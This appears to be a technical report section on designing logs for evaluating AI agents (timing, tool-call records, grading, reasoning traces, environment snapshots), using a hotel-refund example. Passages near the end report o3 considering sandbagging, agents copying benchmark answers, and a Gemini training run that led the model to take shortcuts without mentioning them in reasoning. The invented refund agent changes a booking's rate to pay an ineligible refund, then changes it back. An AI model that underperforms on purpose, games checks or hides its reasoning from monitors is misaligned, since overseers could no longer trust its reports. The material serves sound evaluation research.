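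The data contained 91,189 events from 5,736 students, or about 16 per student. Excluding the time spent reading the introduction, the questions took between 3.15 and 5.09 seconds each. Students tended to answer faster when they chose "never or hardly ever" or "every day" than when they chose something in between. Kroehne and Goldhammer suggest that people decide quickly when an answer clearly does or doesn't apply to them.

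The pattern was weak. For one question, the answer was unrelated to the time, and for the others it accounted for 1.7% to 13.2% of the variation in time. Such a pattern may help researchers study how people answer questionnaires, but it is far too weak to use for judging an individual student. The times also include anything else a student did between two clicks, such as reading ahead.

Students could open a list of all the items, but the platform logged only when they opened it, not when they closed it. Kroehne and Goldhammer could not calculate how long the list had been on the screen, so they removed the 26 students who had opened it. Logging the closing as well would have kept these students in the study.

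### When order is enough and when durations matter

Some evidence rules require only the order of events. An analyst can use that order to check whether the refund agent verified the customer's identity before it paid, or to reconstruct a pupil's final answer from the sequence of selections. For such rules, a running number for each event is enough. It is also more reliable than a time stamp, because two events can fall within the same millisecond.

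Other rules depend on duration. The commonest example is the detection of rapid guessing, where a pupil answers too quickly to have read the question. Ercikan and colleagues describe several ways of choosing the cut-off:

- Take a fixed percentage of the average time. If pupils take 60 seconds on average and the percentage is 10, any answer in under 6 seconds counts as a guess.
- Plot everybody's times and look for two humps, one for guessers and one for the rest. The cut-off is the lowest point between them. If there is only one hump, this method gives no cut-off.
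- Find the time beyond which pupils consistently do better than chance.

The percentage method is the easiest, but it can mislabel a very able pupil as a guesser, so researchers have to check whether the answers it flags are correct only about as often as chance would predict. The method based on chance already includes this check because it uses correctness as well as time.

The precision needed also depends on the purpose. If questionnaire questions take three to five seconds each, recording to a tenth of a second is probably enough. Analysts studying pauses within a typed word need milliseconds, because those pauses last a fraction of a second. Greater precision does not help if the software records the time of the wrong moment, as happened with the typed numbers in PIAAC.

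#### Clocks

A test that runs in a browser has at least two clocks, one on the pupil's device and one on the server. The device can record when the pupil clicked, but the server can record only when the message about the click arrived. Suppose a pupil reads a page for 10 seconds, the message about opening the page takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, and the message about closing it takes 1.1 seconds. By the server's clock, the pupil read for 10.8 seconds. The error is small for one page, but it will be larger for pupils with poor connections.

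The clock on a pupil's device may be minutes wrong. The error cancels out when an analyst calculates a duration from two times recorded on that device, but it can badly distort a duration calculated from times on two different machines. The monitoring company Dynatrace warns that differences between clocks can make one part of an operation appear to start before the operation itself.

A clock can also change during a test, for instance when the computer corrects its time over the internet. Operating systems therefore offer a monotonic clock, which only counts forward and ignores corrections. Oracle's *Open Agent Specification Tracing (Agent Spec Tracing)*, a specification for recording agents' activity, recommends monotonic clocks where possible. It makes sense to compute durations on the device with a monotonic clock and to store separately the time each record reaches the server, so that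 analysts can line up records from different machines.

#### Long pauses

A gap between two logged events means only that the software recorded nothing. The pupil may have been thinking, rereading the question, working on scrap paper or looking out of the window. Greiff and colleagues (2016), as summarised by Ercikan and colleagues, found that pupils who spent very little or very much time on complex problem-solving tasks did worse on average than those in between. Short times suggested that pupils weren't trying or hadn't understood the task. Long times could mean that they were working hard on a problem that was too difficult, or that they were idling.

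Better logging can rule out some of the explanations. If the software records when each page finishes loading and when warning messages appear and disappear, an analyst can subtract the time when the pupil was looking at a blank screen or couldn't do anything because of a warning. Scrolling suggests that the pupil was still reading, and switching to another window suggests the opposite, but an analyst can't use any of these records to tell thinking from daydreaming.

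Analysts often exclude very long times. Kroehne and Goldhammer, for example, discarded times above 120 seconds before calculating averages. Such a limit is reasonable for questions that take four seconds, but it would remove much of the evidence from a difficult mathematics problem. The software should record the actual elapsed time and let analysts choose the limit.

### Where an agent's time goes

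Pauses in an AI agent's log have different causes, and the harness can record most of them. The simplest model of an agent's time has two formulas, which *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) sets out. A call to the language model takes

time to first token + (number of output tokens ÷ tokens per second).

Tool time is the number of calls to each tool multiplied by the time per call, summed over all tools. An agent may also spend time queuing for access to the model, retrying failed requests, or waiting for a person.

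Published measurements differ on which part of the running time is largest, because some agents mostly reason while others spend long periods waiting for experiments to run. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took 71–98% of the running time across its benchmarks. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a simulated desktop took over 70% of the time for one agent, and running experiments took 90% for another. No fixed correction can therefore convert clock time into model time.

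The result also depends on what the researchers count. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that, for coding agents, starting up the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time. Tools took 13–24% of the total, or 20–35% of the time excluding start-up. Averages can also mislead when a few calls are much slower than the rest. On a web-browsing benchmark in *SPORK* (2026), half the tool calls finished within 1.19 seconds, while the slowest 5% took about 70 seconds or more.

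An unmeasured component can appear to take no time. *DynAMO* (2026) first reported a tool time of zero because the software did not time calls to external tools. Reviewers objected, and the corrected share was about 9%. An empty field would have been more accurate than a zero because the time had not been measured.

#### How clock time can mislead

In this invented example, two agents process the same hotel refund correctly. Both use models that take one second to produce the first token and then write 70 tokens per second.

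| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model generating | 60 s | 150 s |
| Tools running | 30 s | 80 s |
| Queueing for the model | 32 s | 5 s |
| Pauses before retries | 93 s | 0 s |
| Waiting for a supervisor's approval | 85 s | 5 s |
| **Clock time** | **300 s** | **240 s** |
| **Working time** | **90 s** | **230 s** |
| Model calls | 8 | 20 |
| Output tokens | 3,640 | 9,100 |

Agent B was a fifth faster in clock time, but agent A used less than half as much working time, made fewer calls and wrote fewer tokens. A was delayed by waiting for a busy server and a slow supervisor. A 270-second limit on clock time would have stopped A and let B finish, while a 200-second limit on working time would have done the reverse.

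The harness spent the 93 seconds waiting after five rejected requests, in pauses of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 seconds. These pauses follow the default in Inspect, the open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Model Concurrency*, the wait starts at 3 seconds and reaches 25 minutes by the tenth request. Heavy demand at the model's provider could therefore add an hour to an attempt without any change in the agent's behavior.

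Inspect calculates working time as clock time minus waiting time. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, waiting time includes queueing, failed requests and the pauses after them, approval of tool calls, and waiting for a person to answer a question. Overlapping waits count only once. Working time can be too low because it excludes time when a program keeps running in the background during a wait. It can also be too high because some model providers do not report how long the successful request took, and Inspect then includes any retries made by the provider's own software. UK AISI advises setting a limit on clock time as well.

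Clock time is still the right measure if the claim is about how long customers wait for a refund. The log should record the components needed to calculate both clock time and working time. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, Inspect records each model call's start time, completion time, number of retries and working time, as well as the model's role. The role field is useful when a second language model plays the customer, because the time that model takes to respond should not count against the agent.

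#### Counting steps and tokens

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) show what the separate components are useful for in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*. They gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to complete scientific tasks with specialist software. The time limit affected Claude Sonnet 5 much more than the largest of the three Qwen models, which are open models from Alibaba. One possible explanation is that Sonnet generated text more slowly.

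The time stamps contradicted this explanation. Sonnet and the Qwen model took about the same time to generate each step (4.6 and 4.5 seconds), but Sonnet spent 73% of its time running code, compared with 55% for the Qwen model, and completed only 3.6 steps per minute to the Qwen model's 6.1. A log of the total time alone would not have shown that the explanation was wrong.

Wiedmann and colleagues had to infer these shares. They counted the time before each model response as generation and the time before each tool result as tool use. This works on almost any trajectory with timestamps, but it counts queueing and retries as generation. They ran the Qwen models on a shared server and found that generation speed varied only moderately between runs, so the error was probably small, though it could be large on a busier server.

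Steps and tokens are useful additions to clock time because they don't depend on how busy the server is, but neither measures effort perfectly. The smallest Qwen model, which generated text fastest, took more and shorter steps, at about the same rate per minute as the larger models or a slightly higher one. A step can also include several tool calls. Models divide text into tokens differently, so 1,000 tokens from one model may hold more text than 1,000 from another. Because each measure is distorted in a different way, the log should include clock time, steps and tokens, with input and output tokens counted separately.

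### Parallel work has no single order

Some agents split a task into branches that run at the same time. Suppose the hotel agent starts two helpers. The first reads the refund policy at 12.0 seconds, and the second issues a refund at 12.4 seconds. An evidence rule that compares time stamps would count this as reading the policy before issuing the refund. For the purposes of the claim, that would be wrong, because the second helper never received the policy.

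Computer scientists have a standard definition for this problem. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, gave three conditions under which one event happened before another:

1. Both events belong to the same process, and one came first.
2. One event is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from one event to the other.

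If none of these holds in either direction, the events have no order, even if their time stamps differ. In the hotel example, no message connects the reading of the policy to the refund. A chain of messages would connect them if the first helper had reported back to the main agent and the main agent had then told the second helper to pay.

The log therefore has to store which event led to which. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API*, part of a widely used open standard for recording what software does, groups events into spans. A span is an operation with a start and an end, and it can have one other span as its parent. In the hotel example, the main agent's span would be the parent of both helpers' spans.

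Parent links show who started each helper but not what information the helper received. A refund may depend on results from two branches, but a span can have only one parent, so OpenTelemetry provides separate links for such cases. Checking the rule about the refund policy also requires logging the messages that each helper received.

Parallel work also affects durations. If one tool runs for 40 seconds and another for 50, and both start together, the tools have used 90 seconds but the customer has waited only 50. An analyst needs start and end times to calculate both figures, because a list of durations gives only the total. Parallel calls may be uncommon for a single agent, since *SPORK* reports that only 15–25% of tool calls in two benchmarks could run alongside the previous call, but they are normal for a team of agents.

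### How the log grows with detail

Sampling at a fixed rate adds rows to a log in proportion to the rate and the length of the test. Sampling the mouse position 20 times per second adds 20 × 60 × 30 = 36,000 rows per pupil in a half-hour test. The simple puzzle game that Kerr and Chung described produced about 3,000 rows per player in the same time, so adding mouse samples would make its log about thirteen times as long. These samples are hard to justify unless an evidence rule uses them or someone needs them to check a specific rival explanation.

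Agent logs can grow much faster than the work they record. A language model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold usually sends it the entire conversation each time. If every step adds *k* tokens and the log stores the full input to every call, then *n* steps require

*k* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens.

Storing each message once requires only *k* × *n*. The table uses 1,100 tokens per step.

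| Steps | Each message stored once | Full input stored at every call | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22,000 tokens | 231,000 tokens | 10.5 |
| 41 | 45,100 tokens | 947,100 tokens | 21 |
| 400 | 440,000 tokens | 88,220,000 tokens | 200.5 |

The middle row resembles a task that Wiedmann and colleagues used, predicting how RNA molecules fold, in which runs averaged 41 steps and about 970,000 input tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is nearly 4 megabytes of text per attempt, most of it repeated. The formula holds only if the scaffold never shortens the conversation. If the scaffold does shorten it, the log grows more slowly but must also record which parts were still in the model's context at each step.

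Software can remove the repetition without losing any evidence. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the result, which makes the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. The reduction is greater for longer tasks, as expected from the table, but a log can still reach several gigabytes.

Other ways of saving space do remove evidence. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model and any calls that fail. This is enough to check that the connection works, but not to investigate an odd response halfway through a run. Inspect also cuts the recorded output of each command in the agent's isolated system to 100 lines. If a test program prints its only failure on line 140, the record of that command will omit it, and an analyst could find it only if it also appears in the result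 the tool returned to the model.

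## Recording what an agent was given, did and submitted

A long tool output can exist in three versions: what the program printed, what the model received and what the log contains. To judge the agent's next move, an analyst needs the version the model received. The same is true of instructions, search results and error messages.

Kirgis and colleagues divide an agent's records into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. Execution is the loop of model responses, tool calls and results. Outputs are the final submission and its grading. Different components produce these records, which affects where programmers have to put the logging code.

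| Part | Record | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions, constraints, starting files and data | Benchmark |
| Inputs | Tools, prompts, planning modules, stop conditions | Scaffold |
| Inputs | Any system prompt added at the model's level | Model provider |
| Execution | Text, written reasoning, requests to call tools | Model |
| Execution | Tool runs, error messages, shortened history | Scaffold |
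| Execution | Replies and changes in the files or database | Benchmark's environment |
| Outputs | Final submission | Model |
| Outputs | Reason the attempt ended | Model, scaffold or harness |
| Outputs | Reference answer or rubric, and the decision | Benchmark, with the harness running the grader |

### Why it is hard to reconstruct what the agent saw

The agent that never looked up the refund policy may already have had it in its instructions. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents, on TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents change flight bookings for simulated customers. HAL's Tool-Calling scaffold puts the airline's policy in the system prompt, while its Generalist scaffold leaves the policy in a file that the agent has to open. An evidence rule that required agents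 to open the policy file would fail every agent on the Tool-Calling scaffold, including those that followed the policy exactly.

Instructions from different components can also contradict each other. Kirgis and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the benchmark's prompt told the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. The conflict reduced accuracy. An analyst who had only the benchmark's prompt would probably have attributed the lower accuracy to the model.

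Users can't see some of the text a model receives. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested how much such text matters. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results available each time. In most conditions, the software inserted a short "memory" about the user as a hidden message just before the question.

One memory described the user as distrusting the mainstream media and developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, compared with 24% without any memory. The average increase across the six models was 6.3 percentage points, and the three OpenAI models never cited these articles. A log of the visible conversation would contain the same question in both conditions, so nobody could use it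 to explain why Opus changed its sources.

Evaluators can also add text by accident. Pi, the open-source scaffold in Hagar's experiment, normally loads any instruction files and add-ons it finds on the computer, so a researcher's personal settings could influence the results. Hagar's software, TRACE, turns off this automatic loading and records what each session loaded.

The environment also gives an agent information. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. This matters for any claim about how an agent behaves when it believes a task is real. The researchers could check for it because the logs included the error messages.

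Finally, an agent may lose access to what it saw earlier, because many scaffolds delete old messages or replace them with a summary when a conversation becomes too long. Suppose the hotel agent reads the refund policy in its second step, and the scaffold later replaces the first twenty steps with a summary that leaves out the 48-hour rule. If the agent then refunds a late cancellation, the full trajectory makes it look as if the agent ignored a rule it could still see. To avoid this mistake, the log should record each deletion or replacement as a separate event, including the removed messages, the text of any summary, and the model or program that wrote it.

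The most reliable solution is to store what the scaffold sent to the model. TRACE saves both the context that the scaffold assembled before each model call and the exact request sent to the provider. This is the closest an evaluator can get to the model's actual input, because anything the provider adds on its own servers stays hidden. Even a log with thousands of tool calls can lack the paragraph of instructions that would explain them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

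### Fields for each run

Some information applies to the whole attempt and needs storing only once.

| Field | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Task, with the version of its text, data and grading criteria | Tasks keep their names when somebody corrects them |
| Model requested and model reported by the provider | A provider can change the model behind a name |
| Versions of the scaffold, harness and tools | A change in any of them can change the agent's behavior or the log |
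| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | The same model can perform differently under other settings |
| Limits on tokens, steps, time and cost | An agent that ran out of budget may have been able to finish |
| Permissions | An agent can't misuse a power it didn't have |
| Memories, instruction files and add-ons loaded | They can change behavior without appearing in the task |
| How the attempt ended | A crash and a wrong answer can both appear as a zero |

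*AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents' results as highly sensitive to prompts, sampling, tool versions and changes in the environment. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends recording exact commit hashes for the environment and the tasks. A commit hash is a code that identifies one precise state of a set of files. A label such as "version 2" is less reliable because someone may edit a file without changing the label.

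Logs should include the harness version, which is easy to forget because the harness doesn't take part in the task. AISI's Inspect changelog lists fixes for one fault that dropped events from the isolated system and another that lost the original exception behind an error. If an old log shows no file changes, an analyst needs the Inspect version to judge whether the agent changed nothing or the harness lost the record.

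Wang and colleagues count permissions as a separate type of information and do not accept an agent's identity as a substitute. For example, suppose the refund agent's payment tool rejects any amount above $100. If the agent never pays out $240, it may be careful, or it may have learned from an error message that larger payments don't work. Without a record of the limit, an analyst could mistake a software restriction for the agent's good judgment.

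How an attempt ended also affects whether an analyst should include it. Dubois and colleagues were able to remove incomplete runs before their analysis because each log had a status field. It makes sense to report how many attempts such a filter removes, because if an agent mostly crashes on hard tasks, excluding the crashes will make it look better than it is.

### Fields for each model call

A record of a model call should contain:

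- the full list of messages sent, or references from which an analyst can rebuild it exactly
- the tools on offer, with their descriptions
- the settings for this call, if they differ from those of the run
- everything the model returned, including requests for tools
- the reason the model stopped
- the numbers of input and output tokens
- any errors and retries, and whether the response came from a cache
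- identifiers for the call, the agent that made it and the provider's response

The record should include the tool descriptions because models are sensitive to their wording, as Hagar notes from earlier research. A longer or more positive description can make a model choose a tool more often. If one agent checks customers' identities and another doesn't, the reason may be differences in how the identity tool was described to them.

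Inspect's record of a model call includes a field for caching. A cache stores responses so that the software can reuse them for identical requests. This saves money, but a reused response isn't a new observation of the model. If an evaluator runs a task ten times and eight runs read the same response from a cache, the agreement among those eight shows very little about the model's consistency.

#### Why the model stopped

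The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lists six reasons a model's response can end. The model can finish normally, request a tool, reach the token limit or produce a preset stop sequence. A guardrail can intervene, or the software can pause the agent to ask a person for input.

Suppose a customer asks for a $240 refund and the agent replies only "I can't refund this booking, but". If the model reached its token limit, the reply is incomplete and an analyst shouldn't guess what would have followed. If a guardrail stopped the model, the record also shows that the guardrail was active, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model without it.

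Stop reasons can also change how evaluators interpret a pass rate. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy detector in 30%. These attempts count as failures, although they don't show that the model lacked the skill.

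A stop reason can't identify every refusal, because a model may refuse politely and end its response normally. Dubois and colleagues first searched their logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the models phrased their refusals in too many different ways. The log therefore needs the model's full text as well. AISI also found that several agents often gave up on difficult tasks without refusing them. In about 30% of their messages, these agents said in some form that they couldn't solve the task with the information provided.

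#### Retries and duplicate records

"Retry" can mean two things. If the provider's server is busy, the harness sends the same request again, and the error never reaches the agent. A count of these retries is usually enough. But if the model returns a malformed tool call and the scaffold prompts it to try again, the model has received new information. The log should store each call in full, because an agent that gets a refund request right on its third attempt is less reliable than one that gets it right immediately.

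Logging software can also record one call twice. In HAL's software, the scaffold reached the model through an intermediate layer. The logging library recorded a call in that layer and again in the provider's client beneath it, with the same response and token counts, and HAL's software added up both records. Liu found that the reported total was exactly double the true one in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had actually cost $74.99.

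Whether a cost was doubled depended on the scaffold and provider, so some agents looked expensive next to others that had spent just as much. This could change the ranking, whereas doubling every cost would not have. Both the doubled and the correct costs looked plausible. Liu recommends adding up only the outermost calls or using the provider's response identifier to remove duplicates, and reporting the ratio of the total with duplicates to the total without them, so that readers can spot the fault if the ratio is exactly two.

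### One tool call, recorded well and badly

In the hotel example, a customer pressed for a $240 refund on an ineligible booking, the agent called the refund tool, and the payment service timed out. Suppose the same customer also has an eligible booking at another hotel. The table shows two ways of recording the call. The details are invented.

| Field | Complete record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
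| Attempt and order | Attempt 12, event 31 | Attempt 12 |
| Requested by | Main agent, in model call 9 | |
| Tool | issue_refund, version 2.3 | issue_refund |
| Arguments | Note (260 characters, in full); booking H-4471; amount $240 | First 200 characters of the note |
| Start and end | 212.4 s and 242.4 s | 242.4 s |
| Result from the tool | None | |
| Error | Payment service didn't respond within 30 s | "Failed" |
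| Text the model received | "No response. The refund may have gone through." | |
| Retries | 0 | |
| Truncation | None | |

An analyst can't tell from the poor record whether the agent tried to refund the ineligible booking, which is the main question of the test. The agent put its explanatory note first, so the 200 characters end before the booking number. If the agent was trying to refund the other booking, it did the right thing. An analyst with the complete record can look up booking H-4471, find that it isn't eligible and conclude that the agent gave in.

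Calute, a software library for building agents, creates an audit record just before an agent uses a tool. The record keeps only a preview of the arguments, up to 200 characters long. This is convenient for someone watching the agent work, but an evidence rule requires the full arguments.

The complete record also helps in judging whether the agent's reply to the customer was accurate. After the timeout, the agent told the customer that it couldn't help. The text it received included a warning that the refund might have gone through, so the agent should have told the customer this. If the tool had instead returned "Refund not permitted", the agent's reply would have been accurate. A log that recorded only "Failed" would not distinguish the two cases.

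The truncation field should show whether the scaffold shortened a tool's output before passing it to the model or the harness shortened only the copy stored for analysts. If the field just says "truncated: yes", an analyst can't tell whether the agent overlooked a line or never received it. Storing the original length, the length sent to the model and the length in the log distinguishes the two cases.

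Arguments can also change on the way to the tool. According to AISI, an earlier fault in Inspect meant that the approval step for a tool call could receive arguments that the software had not validated or had converted differently. In the refund example, a supervisor might approve one amount while the tool received another. Where people or programs approve calls, the log should include the arguments the model wrote, those the approver was shown and those the tool received.

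#### Who wrote the entry

A record should also identify who produced each action. OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, has a source field that can be "agent", "user" or "environment". Liu's study shows that evaluators need a separate value for the grader.

In TAU-bench, the environment adds every executed action to a list. To work out the correct final state of the database, the grader resets the data and runs the reference solution in the same environment, which adds the grader's actions to the list too. HAL then stored the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu compared these lists with the tool calls in the models' own outputs and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete reference solution.

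Anyone analyzing these lists would have credited idle agents with perfect work. Deleting the last few actions from each record wouldn't have fixed this, because in some records the harness had added a closing message after the grader ran, so the grader's actions weren't last. Liu could separate the agent's actions from the grader's only because HAL had also kept the raw model outputs. Grading programs should run in their own copy of the environment, or at least label what they write.

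#### Sub-agents

In the earlier example of two parallel helpers, an analyst needed the messages each helper received and a link to the agent that started it. A full record of a handoff also includes the helper's files, tools and permissions, and the answer it sent back. Wang and colleagues treat communication between agents as a separate place to log, along with the whole run and individual calls to models and tools.

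Such a record can also show which agent made a mistake. If the main hotel agent reads the policy correctly but tells a helper only to "refund booking H-4471", the error lies in the main agent's delegation. The result still counts as a failure when assessing the complete system, but the record helps developers identify which part to fix.

### Recording the grade

Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the grader's input, rubric and decision with the submission. The input is whatever the grader evaluated, such as a final answer, a test result or a copy of the database. The rubric is the rule or reference answer it applied. If a language model does the grading, the log should also include the model's version, full prompt and explanation, because the model can give different verdicts on the same work.

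These records let an analyst find mistakes in the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 tasks of TAU-bench Airline by comparing the instructions, the trajectories and the reference answers. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

The log must also show whether the grader ran. In TAU-bench, grading starts when the agent calls a tool that ends the episode or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist scaffold often ended with an unrequested message to the customer, who usually didn't reply with the stop signal. Without it, the grader never ran, and HAL stored a score of zero. According to Liu, the grader ran in 98% of episodes with Tool-Calling but only 51% with the Generalist.

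Liu examined nine models that HAL had run with both scaffolds, on the 41 tasks whose reference solutions used the database. In the published results, the Generalist's accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than the other scaffold's. Liu then graded the missing episodes under the benchmark's own rule, which raised the Generalist's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed the gap.

Most of this improvement came from tasks in which the correct solution only reads the database, so an agent passes if it leaves the data unchanged. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The rule is lenient, but it had applied to Tool-Calling from the start, so the comparison between the scaffolds is now fairer. HAL's maintainers confirmed the fault and the two others that Liu found in their data: costs were counted twice, and the agents' records included the grader's actions.

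An ungraded attempt should therefore have its own status instead of a zero, and results should include the share of attempts that reached the grader. Someone who reads "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" is unlikely to conclude that the agent failed 70% of the tasks.

The record should also include the grader's version. A newer release of a related benchmark, τ²-bench, changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved attempts, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. As a result, two models swapped places in the ranking.

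### Which questions need which fields

Some analyses need only part of the log. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an analyst looking for capable actions may need only the execution records, while identifying a forbidden shortcut also requires the full instructions and constraints. The table applies this reasoning to common validity questions.

| Question | Fields needed |
|---|---|
| Did the agent fail because it lacked the ability? | Stop reason, full output, tool errors, limits, refusals |
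| Did it break a rule that it knew about? | Full input to the model call before the act, shortenings of the context, tool arguments |
| Did it take a forbidden shortcut? | Instructions and constraints, all tool calls with arguments and results |
| Did it attempt something harmful and fail? | Failed and blocked tool calls, permissions, errors |
| Was the grade correct? | Whether the grader ran, its version, input, rubric and decision |
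| Can we compare this score with an older one? | Versions of the task, model, scaffold, tools and grader; settings and limits |
| Did one agent cost less than another? | Tokens per call, response identifiers, links between nested calls |
| Which agent in a team made the mistake? | Agent identifiers, handoff messages, tools and permissions of each agent |

Rerunning the agent later to record a missing field may be expensive, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

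### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Evaluators who run an openly available model on their own computers can usually store everything it writes. Companies that serve a model over the internet may return the reasoning in full or withhold it, but they often return a summary, or an encrypted block that the scaffold can send back to the model and nobody outside the company can read.

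The log should record which form of reasoning each call returned, since an empty field could mean that the model didn't reason, that the provider withheld the text or that the harness failed to save it. OpenHands keeps plain reasoning text and the provider's own reasoning item in separate fields. Summaries also need a label because the full reasoning may have discussed something the summary leaves out, such as the refund policy.

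Agents also write comments in their ordinary output, such as "I will now check the booking". AISI's cybersecurity agents, for example, used a method that prompts the model to alternate between reasoning and actions. Because the scaffold prompted such comments, the log should record them separately from reasoning that the model produced before its output.

#### What reasoning can show

Written reasoning can reveal intentions that actions don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model considered performing badly on a test of its capabilities, then answered honestly. A model that had never considered performing badly would have given the same final answer. In another case, agents assigned to research questions on the web noted in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and copied the answers from it.

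*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that a reasoning model commonly spelled out its plans to subvert a task, and that another language model was very effective at catching this by reading the reasoning. In the refund example, the agent's reasoning could help explain a wrong payment. An agent that writes "the customer insists, so I will make an exception" has given in to pressure, while one that writes "48 hours means two working days" has misread the policy. Both agents make the same tool call, but their developers would need to fix different things.

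Drawing conclusions from what the reasoning leaves out is much harder. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls written reasoning a boon for safety researchers, but a model may act on a consideration that it never writes down. Training can make this more common.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which it meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

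Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the same run, features associated with shortcuts increased by 26% in the model's solutions. If shortcuts rose at the same rate, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 80 of those 126, down only slightly from 89, and taken 46 without mentioning them, up from 11. An analyst who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

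In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The original run was small and wasn't for a production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Outside evaluators usually don't know whether a model's training put pressure on its reasoning, and they may learn other relevant facts only after testing it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. An evaluator who had recorded the exact model version could later treat that model's reasoning with more caution.

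An evidence rule can therefore treat a stated intention to cheat as a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't take the lack of one as proof of honesty. For the refund agent, the main evidence should come from the tool calls, which would show a switch to the flexible rate even if the agent mentioned only good customer service in its reasoning.

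## Recording the state of the environment

Suppose a customer asks the hotel agent for a $240 refund on an eligible booking. The agent calls the refund tool, gets no answer within 30 seconds, and tries again. The second call succeeds. The table shows the agent's messages alongside the contents of the company's database.

| Time | Agent's trajectory | Database |
|---|---|---|
| 95.0 s | Requests a refund of $240 | |
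| 96.2 s | | New row: refund R-901, $240 |
| 125.0 s | Receives "No response. The refund may have gone through." | |
| 127.0 s | Requests the refund again | |
| 128.1 s | | New row: refund R-902, $240 |
| 128.3 s | Receives "Refunded" | |
| 131.0 s | Tells the customer that it has refunded $240 | |

The payment service had processed the first request, and only its reply got lost. The trajectory shows one successful refund, but the database contains two. The agent should probably have looked up the booking before trying again, but nobody can tell from the messages whether the first payment went through. The evidence rule for eligible bookings requires exactly one refund of the right amount, so an evaluator who applied it to the messages alone would pass an agent that had cost the company an extra $240.

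### Snapshots and change logs

A *snapshot* is a complete copy of the environment at one moment. The simplest method is to take one before the agent starts and another after it finishes, then compare them. The comparison shows differences that nobody thought to look for, such as the second refund, but not changes that were later undone. In an earlier example, an agent switched a booking to the flexible rate so that it could pay a refund. If the agent then switched the rate back, the two snapshots would differ only by the refund.

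A *change log* fills this gap by listing every change in order.

| Change | Record | Field | Old value | New value | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booking H-4471 | Rate | Fixed | Flexible | Agent, tool call 9 |
| 2 | Refund R-903 | Amount | None | $240 | Agent, tool call 10 |
| 3 | Booking H-4471 | Rate | Flexible | Fixed | Agent, tool call 11 |

To see the database as it was when the agent paid, an analyst starts from the first snapshot and applies changes 1 and 2. The old values also let the analyst work backwards from the final state. Storing the resulting values is safer than storing the command that produced them, because a command such as "cancel all unpaid bookings made before today" would select different rows if someone ran it again tomorrow.

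A change log contains only the changes that pass through the component that writes it. If an agent with a command line edits the database file directly, the database program may never log the edit, and every later state an analyst rebuilds from the log would then be wrong. The usual solution is to take snapshots at intervals as well, because the next snapshot would include the edit. To rebuild the state at a given moment, an analyst loads the nearest earlier snapshot and applies only the changes logged between the two.

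How often to take snapshots depends on two quantities:

storage = (snapshots × size of a snapshot) + (changes × size of an entry)

longest rebuilding time = time to load a snapshot + (most changes to apply × time per change)

In an invented example, a long attempt includes 10,000 changes to a 100 MB environment. Each entry in the change log is 1 KB. Loading a snapshot takes 2 seconds, and applying a change takes 0.01 seconds.

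| Snapshots taken | Storage | Longest rebuilding time |
|---|---|---|
| At the start only | 0.11 GB | 102 s |
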